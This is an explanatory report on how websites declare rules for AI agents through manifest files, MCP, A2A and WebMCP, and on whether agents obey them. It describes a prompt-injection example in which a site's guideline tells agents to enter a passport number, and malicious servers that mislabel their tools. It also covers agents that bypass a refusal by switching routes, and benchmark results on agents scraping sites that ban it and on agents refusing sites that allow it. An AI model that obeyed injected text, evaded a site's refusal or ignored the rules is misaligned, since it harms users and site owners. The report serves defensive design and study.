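A site can also direct agents away from its pages altogether. In the format that Cardillo (2026), in *AGENTS.TXT*, proposes, the site lists the API endpoints that agents can use. The airline's entry for booking might be:

```
Capability: book-seat
  Endpoint: https://air.example/api/bookings
  Protocol: REST
  Method: POST
  Auth: oauth2
  Auth-Endpoint: https://air.example/auth/token
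  Rate-Limit: 10/hour
```

This format can express the limit that siteai.json can't, because it accepts limits per second, minute, hour or day. It also lets the airline name a trusted agent and give it a higher limit, which agent-permissions.json doesn't allow. It has no field for human approval, but the airline could leave payment off the list, so that an assistant reserves the seat and the traveller pays on the website.

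Cardillo presents the file as a statement of what agents can do, in contrast to the prohibitions in robots.txt, though optional Allow and Disallow lines can also open or close paths. None of these rules can refer to a button, so a site without an API gains little from the format. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026 and expires on 14 December.

The research paper *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same file name for a different design, which divides agents into classes according to whom they serve and what they intend to do. Its sample file allows personal assistants 100,000 tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process), sets no limit for subscribers' assistants, and requires a licence from crawlers that collect training data. This design might be useful to publishers worried about how much agents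 read, but it would do little for the airline, because an agent could hold many seats while reading very little text.

### Gaps and errors in the file

No airline can anticipate everything an agent might try, and someone will eventually publish a file with a mistake in it. The formats handle both cases differently, and they also disagree about enforcement and free text:

| Format | Action the file doesn't mention | Broken file | Main enforcer | Free text |
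|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | `strict` decides | Treat it as absent and take no extra permission from it | The agent's software | Guidelines for the model |
| siteai.json | `agentAccess` decides, if the site sets it | No rule | The agent, with optional blocking by the site | Data, never instructions |
| AgentManifest | No rule | No rule | The site's endpoints | No rule, but prompts don't count as security |
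| Dutta (2025), in *AGENTS.TXT* | No rule | The whole site is off limits | The agent's software | Comments, which agents ignore |
| Cardillo's agents.txt | Only listed endpoints are open, unless the site adds path rules | No rule | The site's servers | Descriptions for people |

Unlike `strict` in agent-permissions.json, the `agentAccess` setting in siteai.json is optional, and the specification doesn't give a default for it. Its three values are `open`, `restricted` and `minimal`. The A2WF Community Group defines `restricted` as denying by default and `minimal` as denying everything except explicit permissions, but these definitions seem to mean the same thing.

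Agents also only have to fetch siteai.json before their first action other than reading, so an agent could read the airline's customer reviews before it discovers that the file forbids this.

The OpenTerms project takes a permissive approach with its own file, openterms.json. OpenTerms' *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents* describes entries for reading, scraping, using APIs, buying and training models. The project's software for LangChain, an agent-building toolkit, checks the file before an agent uses a web tool and lets the tool run if the file doesn't mention the action. According to OpenTerms, a strict mode blocks the tool when a site has no file at all, whereas `strict` in agent-permissions.json covers actions that an existing file leaves out.

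The newer OpenTerms software looks for the file at two addresses on the site and then consults a registry. The project says it has added entries for 511 services to the registry. An agent may therefore follow a policy that the site did not publish.

Dutta's format has the harshest rule for broken files. It lists paths with ALLOW or DISALLOW, and it begins with a hash, a string that software calculates from the rules. Agents must treat the entire site as restricted if the file has a syntax error or if the hash doesn't match the rules, which happens when someone changes a rule without recalculating the hash.

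This avoids a danger in agent-permissions.json, where one missing field can remove the airline's ban on cancellations. But a typing mistake could turn away every compliant assistant until someone fixes it, while agents that ignore the file keep booking. The hash also gives little protection against an attacker, since anyone who can edit the file can calculate a new hash.

Dutta's sample file fails the test because it gives the SHA-256 hash of empty input, although the file contains three rules. A comment in the sample warns that the hash may not be accurate, but a compliant agent would ignore the comment and stay away from the site. The individual Internet-Draft expired on 10 April 2026.

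A better rule for the airline, between the two extremes, would let an agent that found an error keep searching, since that does little harm, but not book, pay or cancel until the airline fixed the file. AgentManifest's risk grades would suit such a rule, though Jernalczyk doesn't propose it.

### Who has to enforce the rules

Agent-permissions.json, siteai.json and Dutta's format rely mainly on the agent to comply. The A2WF Community Group does also advise sites to limit request rates on their own servers, and permits them to block agents that break the rules.

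The other two Internet-Drafts make the site responsible for enforcement. Cardillo's draft requires servers to enforce every declared restriction and doesn't let them rely on agents to observe rate limits. Jernalczyk's draft requires servers to check authorisation and consent and to guard against duplicate transactions, without relying on text given to a model. A well-run airline should do much of this anyway, but the owner of a small shop may not be able to.

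Bandara and colleagues argue that servers can enforce their agents.txt automatically, so it is not an honour system. Each agent would declare its identity and purpose in headers, which are extra lines in an HTTP request. The server would then apply the policy for that class of agent. They also propose a cryptographic signature to stop one company's agent from posing as another's.

The signature could confirm who runs the agent, but not the purpose the agent declares. A crawler collecting training data could declare itself a personal assistant and get free access. The sample also contains a class for malicious bots, but no malicious bot would declare itself one, so the server would have to identify them by their behaviour, as firewalls already try to do.

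OpenTerms adds receipts for permission checks, each containing the site, the action, the result, the time and a hash of the policy file. If the airline later changed its policy, the hash would help establish which version the assistant had read. In the current software, these receipts stay with the agent's operator and are unsigned.

The software can also produce a signed receipt after the agent acts. Staticlabs' *Open Receipt Specification (ORS)* (2026) presents such a receipt as proof that an agent acknowledged a policy before taking an action. A signature from the agent's side can't prove that by itself. It shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the operator could have written the record after the payment. It also can't reveal a second payment for which the operator made no receipt. Jovancevic's *Verifiable Data Access Contract (VDAC)* proposes a contract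 that both the site and the agent sign and that each request references. The airline would then have its own evidence of what the agent had agreed to.

### Whether agents should obey free text

The airline's rule against holding seats on several flights has to be written as a sentence, because no format has a field for it. Passing such sentences to the language model, as agent-permissions.json does, lets a site express almost any rule, but it also gives a dishonest site a way to manipulate the agent. For example, a shop could publish a guideline that agents MUST enter the customer's passport number in the comments box. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model follow their instructions.

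Marro and colleagues acknowledge the risk and advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input, keep its rules separate from the user's task and restrict which parts can influence critical actions. The agent then has to follow guidelines without letting them harm the user. Developers could start by giving prohibitions more weight than demands, since a demand can make an agent do something new. That would not solve the problem completely, because a prohibition can also work against the user, as when an airline tells agents they MUST NOT compare its fares with those of other airlines.

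The A2WF Community Group avoids the conflict by requiring agents to treat all text fields as data, never as commands. A note in siteai.json can explain a rule but can't create one, so the airline's request to show the full price has no force, even though it is harmless and helps the traveller. Named fields are safer for payments and cancellations because software can check them without relying on a model to interpret a stranger's sentence. Free text is more useful for conduct that the named fields don't cover.

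### Competing names and locations

Several of these formats use the same names for different files:

- **`agents.txt`**: Dutta, Cardillo and Bandara and colleagues each define a different format with this name.
- **`agents.json`**: Cardillo uses it for a JSON version of agents.txt. Ting (2026), in *agents.json*, uses it for a file based on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already read.
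- **`agent.json`**: AgentManifest uses this name, but Di Maio (2026) had already pointed to a separate request to register it in April, three months before that draft appeared.
- **`ai.txt`**: The company Spawning introduced a file with this name in 2023 to let sites opt out of data mining. Cardillo (2026), in *AI.TXT*, proposes a successor that also covers licensing and attribution. Marro and colleagues discuss a third version, with rules about how AI systems process content.

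Shared names can make an agent misread a site's policy. Cardillo's agents look for agents.txt in the `/.well-known/` folder first and then at the top level of the site, where Dutta's agents also look. If the airline publishes Cardillo's version at the top level to welcome assistants, an agent built for Dutta's format would find no hash on the first line and treat the whole site as off limits. In the `/.well-known/` folder, Cardillo's file has the same name as the one from Bandara and colleagues. Both have an `allow` field, but one takes a path and the other takes `true` or `false`.

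A public register could prevent some of these clashes. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps one for names in the `/.well-known/` folder. *Well-Known URIs* (2010), last updated on 7 October 2026, lists A2A's `agent-card.json` but not `agent-permissions.json` or any of the four names above. The register also doesn't cover files at the top level of a site, such as `/siteai.json`.

Different file names also create work. An agent that supported agent-permissions.json, siteai.json, AgentManifest, Cardillo's agents.txt and OpenTerms would have to try 11 addresses to confirm that a site had none of these files. Most developers would probably support one or two formats, so the airline would have to publish several files to reach most agents, and update all of them whenever its policy changed.

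The files could easily disagree. The airline's agent-permissions.json allows 10 booking attempts an hour, while its siteai.json allows one a minute. Neither specification determines which limit applies when a site publishes both. A careful agent would obey both, but another could follow the looser one and still claim to honour a published manifest. Cardillo leaves a similar question open for ai.txt, whose preferences about data use may conflict with those in robots.txt or HTTP headers.

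Even people working on the formats don't know about all of them. When Di Maio sent Wimmer a list of related projects in April, Wimmer replied that some were new to him and welcomed coordination. The projects have not merged since. The two live Internet-Drafts are still at their first version, and W3C's archive *public-a2wf@w3.org from September 2026* (2026) contains only one message, a workshop notice.

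## How does a permission manifest relate to MCP and A2A?

The airline's manifest already lists a timetable API in its `api` field. The same field can also point to services that use MCP or A2A. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, lets an AI application find and call tools on a server. A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, lets one agent hand a task to another. The airline would run these services on its own servers and could refuse any request. A manifest instead covers how an agent behaves on pages that the airline has already sent to the agent's browser.

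### How an MCP server offers tools

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP client is the part of an AI application that sends requests, and an MCP server is the program that answers them. If the airline ran a server, its payment tool might look like this:

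```json
{
  "name": "pay_booking",
  "description": "Pay for a reserved flight",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "booking_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["booking_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false
  }
}
```

The input schema lists what a caller must supply, in this case a booking number. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how a call works. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. The language model picks one based on its description, and the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the result. If the call requests a flight on a past date, the server can return an explanation of the error so that the model can correct it.

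Servers must check every input, control access and limit how often clients call their tools. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login procedure optional, so the airline could open its flight search to everyone and use OAuth for bookings. When a client calls a protected server without a token, the server returns a 401 status code and information on where to get a token. If the client's token doesn't cover payments, the server should refuse `pay_booking` with a 403 and name the missing scope, so the client can ask the traveller for wider access. The server can also leave the tool off that client's list.

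Since July, clients have also had to put the tool's name in an HTTP header, so the airline's firewall can allow `search_flights` and block `pay_booking` without reading the rest of the request. On the website, the firewall would have to work out each request's purpose from its URL and the submitted data.

An MCP server doesn't have to belong to the site, though. It can run on the traveller's own computer and control a browser. Marro and colleagues point out that Claude for Chrome controls its browser through MCP. An agent may therefore use an MCP tool to click the airline's payment button. The manifest's page rules still apply to that click, because the agent is operating the page.

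### Why a client shouldn't trust a stranger's annotations

The `annotations` field in the example tells the client how risky a tool is. It can hold four hints besides a display title, and each has a default for servers that leave it out:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something, not just add to it | `true` |
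| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | `true` |

A client might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before a destructive one. The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them treats a tool without hints as destructive. Many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

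The server writes its own annotations, so a malicious one could label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. A client that believed the label would skip the confirmation that might have prevented the deletion, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a March post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

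Acting on a warning from an unknown site is less risky for a client than acting on a reassurance from one. For example, if an unknown shop labels its purchase tool as destructive, a client that acts on the label only asks the user an extra question.

Accurate annotations can also mislead, because no hint covers spending money. The airline could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to `false` for `pay_booking`, since a payment adds a record and deletes nothing. A client that asked for approval only before destructive calls would pay without asking the traveller. MCP recommends that clients seek confirmation for sensitive operations, but it lets them decide which operations are sensitive. The airline can mark the payment button with `human_in_the_loop` in agent-permissions.json.

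### Handing a task to another agent with A2A

An MCP client chooses a particular tool. With A2A, an agent describes a job and lets the receiving agent decide how to do it. The sender never sees the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

Suppose the airline runs an agent that rebooks passengers after a cancellation. It describes this agent in an Agent Card, a JSON file that normally sits at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`:

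```json
{
  "name": "Example Air rebooking agent",
  "description": "Finds new flights after a cancellation",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://air.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
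  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "rebook",
      "name": "Rebook a trip",
      "description": "Replace a cancelled flight",
      "tags": ["flights", "rebooking"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Other agents read the skills listed on an agent's A2A card to decide whether to send it work. The card can also list security schemes, which are ways for a caller to prove its identity, but specification.website's *A2A agent cards* classes these as optional.

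The traveller's assistant sends the airline's agent a message, and the agent opens a task. The task can pause in `INPUT_REQUIRED` while the traveller chooses between two flights, or in `AUTH_REQUIRED` until the traveller logs in. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The airline's agent might reject a request to rebook someone whose flight is still running. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation, so an assistant can't look up or cancel another customer's task.

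The distinction between MCP and A2A may not last. In August 2026, MCP's maintainers set up a working group. Under Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter*, the group is considering whether MCP needs an extension for reaching remote agents. If MCP gets one, an `mcp` entry in a manifest could lead to either a tool that does exactly what the caller asks or an agent that chooses its own method, and the assistant would have to connect to find out which.

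### Tools inside the page

WebMCP puts tools in the web page, so a site can offer them without running an MCP server. A script on the page registers each tool with the browser, along with a name, a description, an input schema and a function. When an agent in the browser calls the tool, the browser runs that function in the page, where the user may already be logged in. Developers can also turn an HTML form into a tool by annotating it.

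Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking widget. With WebMCP, an agent chooses among three tools instead of interpreting about 40 page elements. One tool, `bookSlot`, takes a date, time, name and email address and passes them to the site's booking system. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), a tool can have the browser ask the user to confirm a sensitive action such as a purchase.

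WebMCP was still experimental in late 2026. Chrome has offered it since version 149 as an origin trial, which lets registered sites use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reported in September that the trial would run through Chrome 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported WebMCP. Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed an Edge trial ending on 17 November. The specification is a draft from a W3C Community Group and isn't on W3C's standards track. At least one browser vendor opposes it, and the main browsers are very unlikely to all adopt the current design, according to Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*. Even so, Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products by August.

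Unlike agent-permissions.json, the WebMCP design has a rule for pages embedded in other pages. For example, a payment company's card form inside the airline's page can't register tools unless the airline's page allows it.

But the manifest format has no verb for calling a WebMCP tool. The closest is `execute_script`. If the airline forbids that verb to protect its payment form, a cautious driver might also refuse to call the tools the airline built for agents. With `strict` set to `true`, the driver might refuse them even without that ban, because no rule could clearly permit them.

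### Who can refuse

The four arrangements put the power to refuse in different places:

| Arrangement | Who declares | Who executes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | The site owner, in the manifest | The agent's driver, on the page | The driver, or the site's server if the action sends it a request |
| MCP | The server's operator, in the tool list | The MCP server | The server, or the client before it calls |
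| A2A | The receiving agent's operator, in the Agent Card | The receiving agent | The receiving agent |
| WebMCP | The page's script, when it registers a tool | The same script, in the user's browser | The script, or the server behind it |

The airline's server can still reject a payment made through its website, but the request may not show whether an agent or the traveller clicked. A call to `pay_booking` identifies the action, and the token links it to an account. An agent may be able to read or scroll a page without sending a request, so only the agent's software can prevent those actions.

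### Why the manifest points away from the page

If the airline adds an MCP server, it can advertise it beside the timetable API:

```json
"api": [
  {
    "type": "openapi",
    "endpoint": "https://air.example/timetable.yaml",
    "description": "Flight times and free seats"
  },
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "endpoint": "https://air.example/mcp",
    "docs": "https://air.example/docs/mcp",
    "description": "Search for flights, reserve seats and pay"
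  }
]
```

It would advertise the rebooking agent with a third entry of type `a2a`. WebMCP has no entry type of its own. Its tools exist only while a page is open, so an entry would have no separate service to point to.

Marro and colleagues prefer these routes because they are more efficient and reliable than operating a web page, and easier to audit. The site keeps control and can see what agents are doing. The agent gets an interface that doesn't change with the page layout, and it is less likely to misread what a control does. The agent's software should show the entries to the language model during planning, so that the model can choose an API before it starts clicking.

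The manifest doesn't list the server's tools, so the agent has to connect to the server to find out what it offers. If the airline's server took bookings but had no tool for requesting a wheelchair, the agent would go back to the page to request one.

The sample MCP entry in the paper has an address beginning with `mcp://`, but MCP's own examples of valid server addresses all begin with `https://`. A client that used the sample address as written might not be able to connect.

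### One booking by two routes

Suppose the traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon, and the assistant could use either the website or the airline's MCP server.

| Step | On the website | Through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The driver reads the page rules in the manifest | The client follows the `api` entry and requests the tool list |
| Search | The agent types "Lisbon" and reads the results | The client calls `search_flights` with the destination and date |
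| Reserve | The agent clicks `#book`, and the driver counts one of the 10 clicks it may make that hour | The client calls `reserve_seat`, and the server counts the call and returns a booking number |
| Approve | The driver stops at `#pay` and asks the traveller | The server answers the `pay_booking` call with a question for the traveller |
| Pay | The driver clicks, and the browser sends a POST request | The client repeats the call with the traveller's answer, and the server takes the payment |

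MCP doesn't keep a session open between calls, so the model has to pass the booking number back each time. The server should check on every call that the token gives access to that booking. Otherwise, anyone who learned the number could pay for the booking or change it.

The server's question is a feature of the current version of MCP. In place of a normal result, the server returns something like this:

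```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "approve_payment": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay €184 for the flight to Lisbon, including one bag?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approved"]
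        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The database company Supabase plans to use such questions to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. The airline could tie the traveller's approval to a particular price, which `human_in_the_loop` can't do. If a baggage fee changed the total, the server could request approval again. It could also request approval only for fares above €200.

The server still can't verify who answered, because the client sends the answer, and a badly built client could fill in `true` without showing the traveller anything. But the airline at least has a record of the question and the reply.

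Rate limits also work better on the MCP server, because it can count every call made for one account, while the manifest limits each running copy of an agent separately.

### When the page and the tools disagree

A site's manifest may forbid an action on its pages that the site also offers through an MCP tool. For example, a shop's manifest might forbid agents to click "Buy" while its MCP server has a tool called `purchase`. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group doesn't specify which prevails. The group's priority rules only rank page rules against each other. An agent that calls `purchase` doesn't click anything, so it can claim to have followed the manifest.

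The shop might well approve, but an agent can't tell from the manifest. The shop may have closed the button to agents to move their purchases to a server where it can limit and record them. Or it may want no automated purchases at all, and the tool may be left over from a trial or meant for one business partner.

An action guideline such as "MUST NOT buy anything" would express the second policy more clearly than a rule about a button. But the paper and the repository both describe guidelines as rules for what agents do on the web page, so this one might not apply to the tool. The shop can explain its intent in the entry's `description` field, for example with "Use this service for purchases, because the Buy button is for people", but that helps only if the language model reads and follows it. If the shop wants no automated purchases, it should remove the tool or make the server reject the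 call.

The opposite conflict may be more common. The airline's MCP server could refuse a payment because the traveller's token doesn't cover it, while the manifest lets agents click `#pay` once the traveller agrees. Marro and colleagues let agents return to the page when the site has no API for the task, but they don't discuss cases where an API exists but refuses the request. An assistant could treat the refusal as a reason to try the website, bypassing the airline's decision. Similarly, if the page and the MCP server each have a separate limit of 10 booking attempts, an assistant could make 20. The airline can prevent this by counting attempts in its booking system, which both routes use.

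Until the specification has a rule, agent developers could adopt a cautious one. If the page forbids an action that a tool offers, the agent would use the tool only if the page's manifest advertises the tool's server. Any requirement for human approval on the page would also apply to the tool, and an agent refused on one route would not try the other. The agent would rely on its language model, rather than a check in code, to recognise that `pay_booking` and `#pay` do the same thing.

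The agent might also never see the conflict, because it can find the airline's A2A agent through an Agent Card without opening the manifest. MCP Server Cards, a proposal for similar files that describe MCP servers, would also let it skip the manifest. Both kinds of card describe a service and how to connect to it, but the page rules are in the manifest. An agent that starts from a card has to fetch the manifest too in order to notice a conflict.

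The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group excludes agent-to-agent interactions from its specification, although the `api` field accepts A2A endpoints. Suppose the traveller's assistant uses A2A to pass the booking to a travel agency's agent, which then opens the airline's website. The manifest requires human confirmation before payment, but the agency's agent has no direct contact with the traveller. It could set the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and wait for an answer, which the assistant might get from the traveller or supply itself. An employee of the agency might approve the payment instead, and that could count as compliance because the manifest doesn't specify which human has to confirm.

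### Will tools make page rules unnecessary?

Google Chrome Labs promotes WebMCP with the slogan that agents use tools, "not scraping". If agents come to work that way, page rules will apply to little of what they do. The airline could offer a tool for each action it allows and have its server refuse the rest. It would no longer need selectors that stop working after a redesign, or have to worry about whether a click counts as submitting a form.

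For now, much of MCP's growth seems to come from software that operates web pages. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of an increase in general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or computer.

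These figures are only a rough guide to what happens on shopping and travel sites. Stein estimated use from downloads, about 90% of which were for software development. Customers don't need to download an MCP server that a company runs for them, so the count probably misses much of the activity that would support Google's view. The data also end in the month Google first previewed WebMCP.

A stronger reason to doubt that page rules will disappear is that adding a tool doesn't remove the button. The airline still needs its website for people, and agents can use the same pages. Many sites will offer tools for only some tasks, and small ones may offer none. Google also designed WebMCP mainly for a browser with a person present, which leaves out many agents that run unattended on a company's servers.

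Wimmer, the founder of the A2WF group, argues that tools make a policy file more necessary. In an April 2026 reply to Di Maio, Wimmer wrote that WebMCP declares which tools an agent can call and siteai.json the conditions for calling them, such as rate limits, authentication and human verification. Wimmer made a similar distinction between agent cards, in which agents describe themselves, and siteai.json, which states what the site expects of them.

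Wimmer's examples don't fully support the argument, because an MCP server can already limit calls, require a login and request approval. For a tool on the airline's own server, a policy file would mostly give advance notice of rules the server enforces. This has some value, because if the file shows that the traveller must log in, an assistant can arrange that before choosing a flight and won't lose the seat while waiting for a token. But the airline would have to keep the file consistent with the server, and the server's rule would apply whenever they differed.

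The case for a policy layer is stronger when no single server sees the whole transaction. The airline may want one limit on booking attempts across its website and its tools, or human approval of payments, whichever route the agent uses. It may also care about conduct its servers can't observe, such as whether the assistant showed the traveller the full price.

Some of this policy could end up inside MCP. By March 2026, MCP had received five proposals for new annotations or closely related features, including one on trust and sensitivity from contributors at GitHub and OpenAI. But the MCP project advises that a rule that works only if an annotation is true belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool, not in the annotation. By that test, agent-permissions.json would hold only rules that are still useful when some agents ignore them, such as a request to limit searches,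 and the airline would have to enforce its payment rule on the server.

The present format also poorly suits rules that cover several routes, because it ties its enforceable rules to page elements. The airline would need to name an action once and have the rule apply wherever an agent performs it. The `checkout` entry in siteai.json comes closer to this. Tools would also help the language model recognise a checkout, since `pay_booking` has a name and a description.

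## How reliably can an agent follow a manifest?

An agent can follow resource rules far more reliably than action guidelines. Ordinary code can enforce a rule against clicking the airline's cancel button, whatever the language model proposes. But code can't recognise every way of hoarding seats, so a guideline against hoarding works only if the model reads and follows it.

### Checking a resource rule in code

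Marro and colleagues put the check in the driver, between the model's instruction and the page, so a blocked click never reaches the page. The check works whether or not the model has read or understood the rule.

The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's Python library does the lookup. It fetches the manifest, validates it against the schema and keeps a copy. Before each action, the developer's code passes the manifest, a verb and an element to a function called `validate_interaction`. The function returns `allowed`, which is true or false, and `requirements`, which lists conditions such as human confirmation. A developer could guard clicks like this:

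```python
result = validate_interaction(
    manifest, verb="click_element", element=button
)

if not result.allowed:
    report_refusal(button)
elif result.requirements.get("human_in_the_loop"):
    if traveller_approves(button):
        driver.click(button)
else:
    driver.click(button)
```

The library supplies only `validate_interaction`, and the developer writes the rest. For the airline's cancel button, `allowed` is false, so the developer's code reports a refusal. For the payment button, `allowed` is true, but `requirements` contains `human_in_the_loop`, so the code prompts the traveller first.

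A developer who looked only at `allowed` would therefore let the agent pay without asking. Rate limits also need extra code, because the library passes the limit of 10 booking attempts an hour to the agent's software, which has to count the clicks and keep the count if the agent restarts.

The developer of an agent that makes real bookings also has to make sure it checks the element that is in the browser at the moment of the click. The library's introductory example instead downloads the page separately and selects the element from that copy, though developers can supply their own source. A separate copy may not reflect the traveller's login or anything scripts have added since the page loaded, so the payment button might not be in it.

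### Where the check stops working

The manifest check protects the airline only from actions that pass through it and that the driver can match to a page element. Marro and colleagues wrap the driver's submit command in it as an example, but drivers have many other commands, and the developer has to wrap each one that a rule might cover.

Matching is harder when an agent works from screenshots, because the model may give a position on the screen instead of naming a button. The driver then has to work out which element is at that position. If the airline draws its seat map as a single image, every seat belongs to the same element, so no resource rule can allow ordinary seats and forbid the exit row.

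*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a related system in which the user, rather than the site, grants permissions. For example, a traveller might let an agent read July's calendar entries but not change them. A configuration file for each web page uses CSS-like selectors to link elements to permissions. The software hides every element the agent lacks permission for before the agent sees the page, and checks again whenever the page changes. This suits agents that work from screenshots, because the model can't target a button that isn't in the screenshot.

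Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted, partly because a model can misjudge a request. For example, it might buy a flight when the user only asked it to find a good one. Their system can block the purchase, but it can't make the agent choose a suitable flight.

Some of the difficulties they describe would also affect a manifest. Many sites randomise identifiers and class names to deter scrapers, so a selector that works in one session may fail in the next. If the airline did this, its rule for `#pay` would soon match nothing. AC4A finds these elements by more stable features, such as labels, and the airline could do the same with a standard selector like `button[aria-label="Pay"]`.

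The same element can also do different things at different times. A calendar's "Save" button saves an event on whatever date is in the form, so AC4A reads the date from the page and checks whether the agent's permission covers it. A later version of the manifest format could use the same method to read the fare beside a payment button and require approval only above a certain price.

AC4A lets the agent access any element that matches no selector, much as a manifest does when `strict` is `false`. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most of a page, such as its headings and logos, needs no protection. But the agent can also access a payment button if whoever wrote the selectors forgot to cover it.

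When the software blocks an action, it has to tell the model, or the model may keep trying. AC4A has four modes for handling a blocked action. In three of them, the agent either asks the user for permission, suggests a workaround, or presents a draft permission for approval. In the fourth, the software grants whatever permission the agent seems to need, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure.

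The right response depends on the manifest's rule. The agent should ask the traveller before using the payment button, because the airline requires approval. Asking doesn't help with the cancel button, because the traveller can't waive the airline's ban. The agent also shouldn't try to cancel another way, such as through the airline's chat window, even though no resource rule in the airline's file prohibits it.

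### Do models obey a site's written rules?

The driver's check doesn't cover guidelines. Instead, the library turns them into text for the model's prompt. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee compliance, and they say the same of any attempt to constrain a language model with natural language.

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents comply with a site's rules. It tested six agents on scraping, the automated collection of website content, across 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt, and 269 did not. The agent's task was to scrape a site's landing page, using a tool that could fetch up to five pages. An agent complied if it fetched nothing from a site that prohibited scraping except the terms or robots.txt.

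The researchers worded the task in eight ways. The neutral prompt contained only the task. Six others added increasingly detailed legal information, from a reminder that most sites have legal terms to the full text of the site's rules and a warning that breaking them could be a breach of contract or violate computer misuse law. The last told the agent to ignore the rules. The table gives the share of the 1,626 sites on which each agent complied under four of the prompts.

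| Model | Neutral | Links to the rules | Full rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

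Instructing the agents to comply with the site's rules raised Claude's compliance to 40.1% and Gemini's to 26.8%. Pasting the rules into the prompt worked much better, even without an instruction to follow them. Claude then complied on 83.6% of the sites, Gemini on 75.2% and GPT-5.2 on 73.9%, but Qwen on only 2.9%. This supports the library's approach of putting guidelines into the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to look for them.

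An agent can look up a site's rules and still break them. When GPT-5.2 received links, it fetched robots.txt for every prohibited site and a terms page for 82.8% of them, but it complied on only 14.2%.

However, the comparison between linked and pasted rules may exaggerate the benefit of pasting. The agents' tool cut off each page after 8,000 characters, while pasted terms could run to 100,000. Some links also led to the wrong page. Microsoft's, for example, led to a page about recycling, and Claude scraped the site after noting that it couldn't verify the real terms. A manifest would avoid both problems, because software can fetch a short file from a known address.

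Few agents openly rejected the rules. Imperial and colleagues examined 535 violations in which the agent had given a reason. In 69.7% of them, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permitting scraping. The agent said the terms weren't binding in only 0.9%. The reasons agents gave may not be what caused their behaviour.

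Relying on robots.txt was a serious mistake, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites (63%) stated their ban only in their terms. The agents often seem to have treated the machine-readable file as the site's whole policy. If they treated a manifest the same way, they would take its rules seriously but might assume that anything it didn't mention was allowed. The software around a model matters too. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and xAI's search agents don't honour robots.txt.

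In the scraping test, GPT-5.2 also obtained content from 409 sites through outside services that fetch a page and pass on its text. If a web agent did this with the airline's site, its driver would never open the airline's page and would have no element to check.

### Refusing too much

An agent that refused every task would comply perfectly, but it would be useless to an airline that wants bookings. Imperial and colleagues therefore also measured how often agents refused to scrape the 269 sites without a ban. The difference between the two refusal rates indicates how well an agent distinguished sites with a ban from sites without one.

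| Who, and under which prompt | Refused where scraping was banned | Refused where it wasn't | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
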